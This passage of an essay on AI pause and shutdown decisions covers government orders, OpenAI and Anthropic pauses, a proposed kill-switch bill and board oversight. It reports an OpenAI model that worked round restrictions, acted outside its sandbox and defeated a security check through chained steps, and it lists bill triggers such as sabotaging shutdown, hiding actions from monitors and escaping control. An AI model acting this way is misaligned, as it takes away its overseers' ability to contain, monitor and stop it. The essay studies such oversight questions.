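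Some of the people involved may also have already favoured action. The administration had quarrelled with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and the National Security Agency had reportedly pressed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Sacks denied that the military dispute played any part. Even officials acting in good faith could have given Amazon's report more weight because they already distrusted Anthropic.

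It might have helped if the Commerce Department's own AI testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had tried the same requests on other models. Anthropic had made this comparison by the evening of the order, so it need not have taken weeks. Neither Axios nor Herrera and Nolan mention CAISI in their accounts of that Friday. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later tested the safeguards from before and after the change and found both extraordinarily strong.

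The government took about a day to stop the models after Jassy's call and 18 days to let them return fully. Stopping quickly and restarting slowly makes sense if a stop causes little disruption and a restart is risky, but this stop caused a lot of disruption because Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI also decided to stop work more than once that summer, and the first decision followed behaviour its staff had seen themselves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, available to some employees, that could work alone for very long periods. When the model met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way round it, and it sometimes acted outside the isolated environment meant to contain it. In one case, its steps could look acceptable individually but together defeated a security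 check. The company's tests before deployment had missed this tendency.

OpenAI paused access to the model. Staff turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines whole tasks as well as single actions. They then replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The company then restored limited access. Several weeks later, on July 20, it reported that it had seen no serious evasion since.

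The pause was an easy decision, because the misbehaviour had already happened and few people depended on the model. The earlier judgment that the model was ready for internal use looks more like an error, though limited access kept the consequences small. The restart was a harder decision, because staff had to predict how the model would behave on tasks they had not replayed. Only OpenAI has assessed whether that prediction was right.

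OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company had found the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Under the company's safety policy, a model has such capabilities if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI therefore paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. A White House official told Axios that the company had volunteered its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

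On August 18, along with its 30-minute rule, OpenAI revealed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. The pause covered its latest models intended for release and gave staff time to strengthen security and extend monitoring. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that the breach of Hugging Face had made the new safeguards more urgent, but that they were not a direct reaction to it.

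OpenAI's safety policy had already committed it to pausing at the critical threshold, much as a clinical trial sets stopping rules before the first results arrive. The words "cannot rule out" also mean that OpenAI should lean towards pausing when in doubt. A fixed rule reduces the influence of hope and commercial pressure on the decision, but people still have to judge whether the evidence has reached the threshold.

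Nobody can say whether the August pauses prevented any harm or were false alarms. One could also argue that they were too small, since Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development. Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, but outsiders cannot easily check this. OpenAI does not say who ordered any of its pauses, or whether anyone objected.

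### A shutdown power for one official

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9917. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a powerful AI. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither would have a vote, so one person would make the decision.

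Under the sponsor's draft of July 13, 2026, the Secretary could act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

- the AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- the AI does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the AI hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
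- the AI escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

This trigger guards against needless shutdowns but delays action. The Secretary would have to wait for the harm to occur in the case of deaths or economic damage. The other three cases allow earlier action, but only if somebody notices what the AI is doing, so an AI that successfully hides its actions would not trigger the power.

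The draft also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which preceded the bill, began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill might not have covered it. The bill would probably not have covered Amazon's jailbreak either, because researchers found it through testing and the model had not escaped anyone's control.

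A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, so the AI would stay stopped by default. The Secretary would be reviewing their own decision, and Staw's experiment suggests that people find it hard to give up their own failing choices. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The judges would not have made the original decision, but they probably would not rule quickly.

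The draft requires a company to preserve the model's weights after an order, so officials could reverse a mistake. The Secretary would also have to order action in proportion to the incident, which doesn't have to be a full shutdown. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

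The European Union has given a similar power to a larger body. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company, and the Commission can make any promises from it binding. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. This process gives officials more chances to discover a false alarm than a letter sent on a Friday afternoon, but an AI that acts quickly could do a lot of harm during the dialogue.

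### When Anthropic's board must approve

Companies mostly set their own rules about who may decide. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, experts inside the company write a Risk Report on its models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment may go ahead. They normally inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, only after deciding.

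The board and the Trust must both approve the report if a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger beyond what other companies' models already pose. It can be true even when the total danger is high, and a company under competitive pressure has an obvious reason to find it convincing.

Adding approvers can stop many more dangerous AIs. Suppose that each of the four approvers has the same error rates as the steady overseer, all four must agree before an AI goes ahead, and the scores behind their judgments have a correlation *ρ* of 0.5 because they read the same report. A dangerous AI would then get past the two executives about 9% of the time, but past all four only about 3%. If their errors were independent, the figures would be 4% and 0.2%. More approvers also raise more false alarms. With independent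 errors, two approvers would block 19% of safe systems and four would block 34%.

However, the policy brings in the two extra bodies only when the executives rely on a marginal-risk argument, which they do when they already recognise that AI systems like theirs pose a high risk. If the executives have overlooked the danger, they will report that the risk is low on its own terms, and nobody else has to approve. The two bodies are therefore not involved in the cases where they could catch a danger the executives missed.

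Other parts of the policy partly fill this gap. At least 200 employees receive the full report, staff can report breaches anonymously, and the Trust can request an outside review. An outside review is compulsory only if a report covers an AI that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The policy lets these readers raise concerns but gives none of them a vote.

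The policy also covers going ahead more fully than stopping. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not make its models safe enough, with an exception if competitors did not do the same. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, and may still choose to pause at any time.

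Williams and Freund thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. But they preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep, and they saw value in the new reports. They also noted, as an argument for dropping the old rule, that it gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could force a pause. A strict stopping rule can therefore cause misses if the people who must obey it also judge the evidence. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could require the board's approval for every model above a certain capability, so that the board would judge these models whether or not the executives saw a problem.

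### Would a board hold to a decision to stop?

A board's approval is useful only if the board can stick to an unpopular decision. Sceptics can cite OpenAI, where four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. Within days, one of the four publicly regretted the decision. Altman returned as chief executive in less than a week, and three of the four left the board.

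A board may have the legal right to take a drastic step but lack the power to maintain it. Shutting down a company's most profitable AI would threaten the income of investors, business partners and employees who own shares. If they could force the board to restart a dangerous AI after five days, a correct decision to stop it would turn into a miss.

The comparison is imperfect because the directors removed a person rather than stopping an AI, and a law firm's later review found that their decision did not arise from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. They also explained very little in public. A board that could show employees a record of an AI evading its controls might keep far more support. OpenAI's staff do not appear to have revolted against the pauses of 2026, although these were temporary and announced by the company's own leadership.

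An individual would face this pressure too. A safety officer who stopped an AI alone could be fired the next day, whereas a whole board is harder to remove. The OpenAI case therefore supports deciding in advance who may restart an AI, and on what evidence, more than it supports giving the decision to one person.

### What so few cases can show

The cases are hard to compare fairly because they differ in almost every relevant way, including the kind of AI, the evidence and the possible harm.

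| Decision | Who decided, as far as outsiders know | How fast | Error alleged | Is the truth known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to Grok, May 2025 | An unnamed person who bypassed review | xAI reversed it the same week | Harmful change | Yes, but not the motive |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Unnamed people at OpenAI | Rollback after three days | Harmful change, despite testers' doubts | Yes |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The Commerce Secretary, after talks among officials | About a day after Jassy's call | False alarm, according to Anthropic; a miss by Anthropic, according to officials | Disputed |
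| Pause of the long-running model, reported July 2026 | Unnamed people at OpenAI | Unknown | A miss in the tests before internal use | Mostly, from OpenAI's own account |
| Pauses in work on Astra and in training, August 2026 | Unnamed people at OpenAI | Astra: within a day of the finding | Perhaps a false alarm, perhaps too small a pause | No |

In three of the five cases, nobody outside the company knows whether one person or a group decided. An individual apparently made the Grok edit, but broke the rules in doing so. The person who decided on the June 2026 order has been named, but the facts are disputed. None of the five cases is therefore usable evidence of whether groups or individuals err less.

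Clearer records of a few cases would not be enough either. As with the missile-warning conferences, even a poor committee could get a handful of decisions right by luck. If an individual missed 20% of dangerous systems and a committee missed 6%, each would need to judge about 80 dangerous systems for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The companies also chose what to publish. OpenAI described pauses that make it look careful, and its account of the GPT-4o update appeared after millions of people had already seen the fault. If a company considered stopping an AI, decided against it and avoided harm only by luck, the public would probably never hear about it. A company could just as easily keep a needless pause quiet.

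The cases are more useful for showing how particular decisions went wrong. Feedback from flattered users misled OpenAI about the GPT-4o update, and in June 2026 officials acted before the public had any independent comparison of Fable 5 with other models. A larger group with the same evidence could have made the same decisions.

Companies could make future cases far more informative with little effort. For each decision, they could record who took part, how each person judged the case before any discussion, what evidence they had and what would happen if they did not decide. An outside body could collect these records, including alarms that led to nothing, and publish the totals once they were no longer sensitive.
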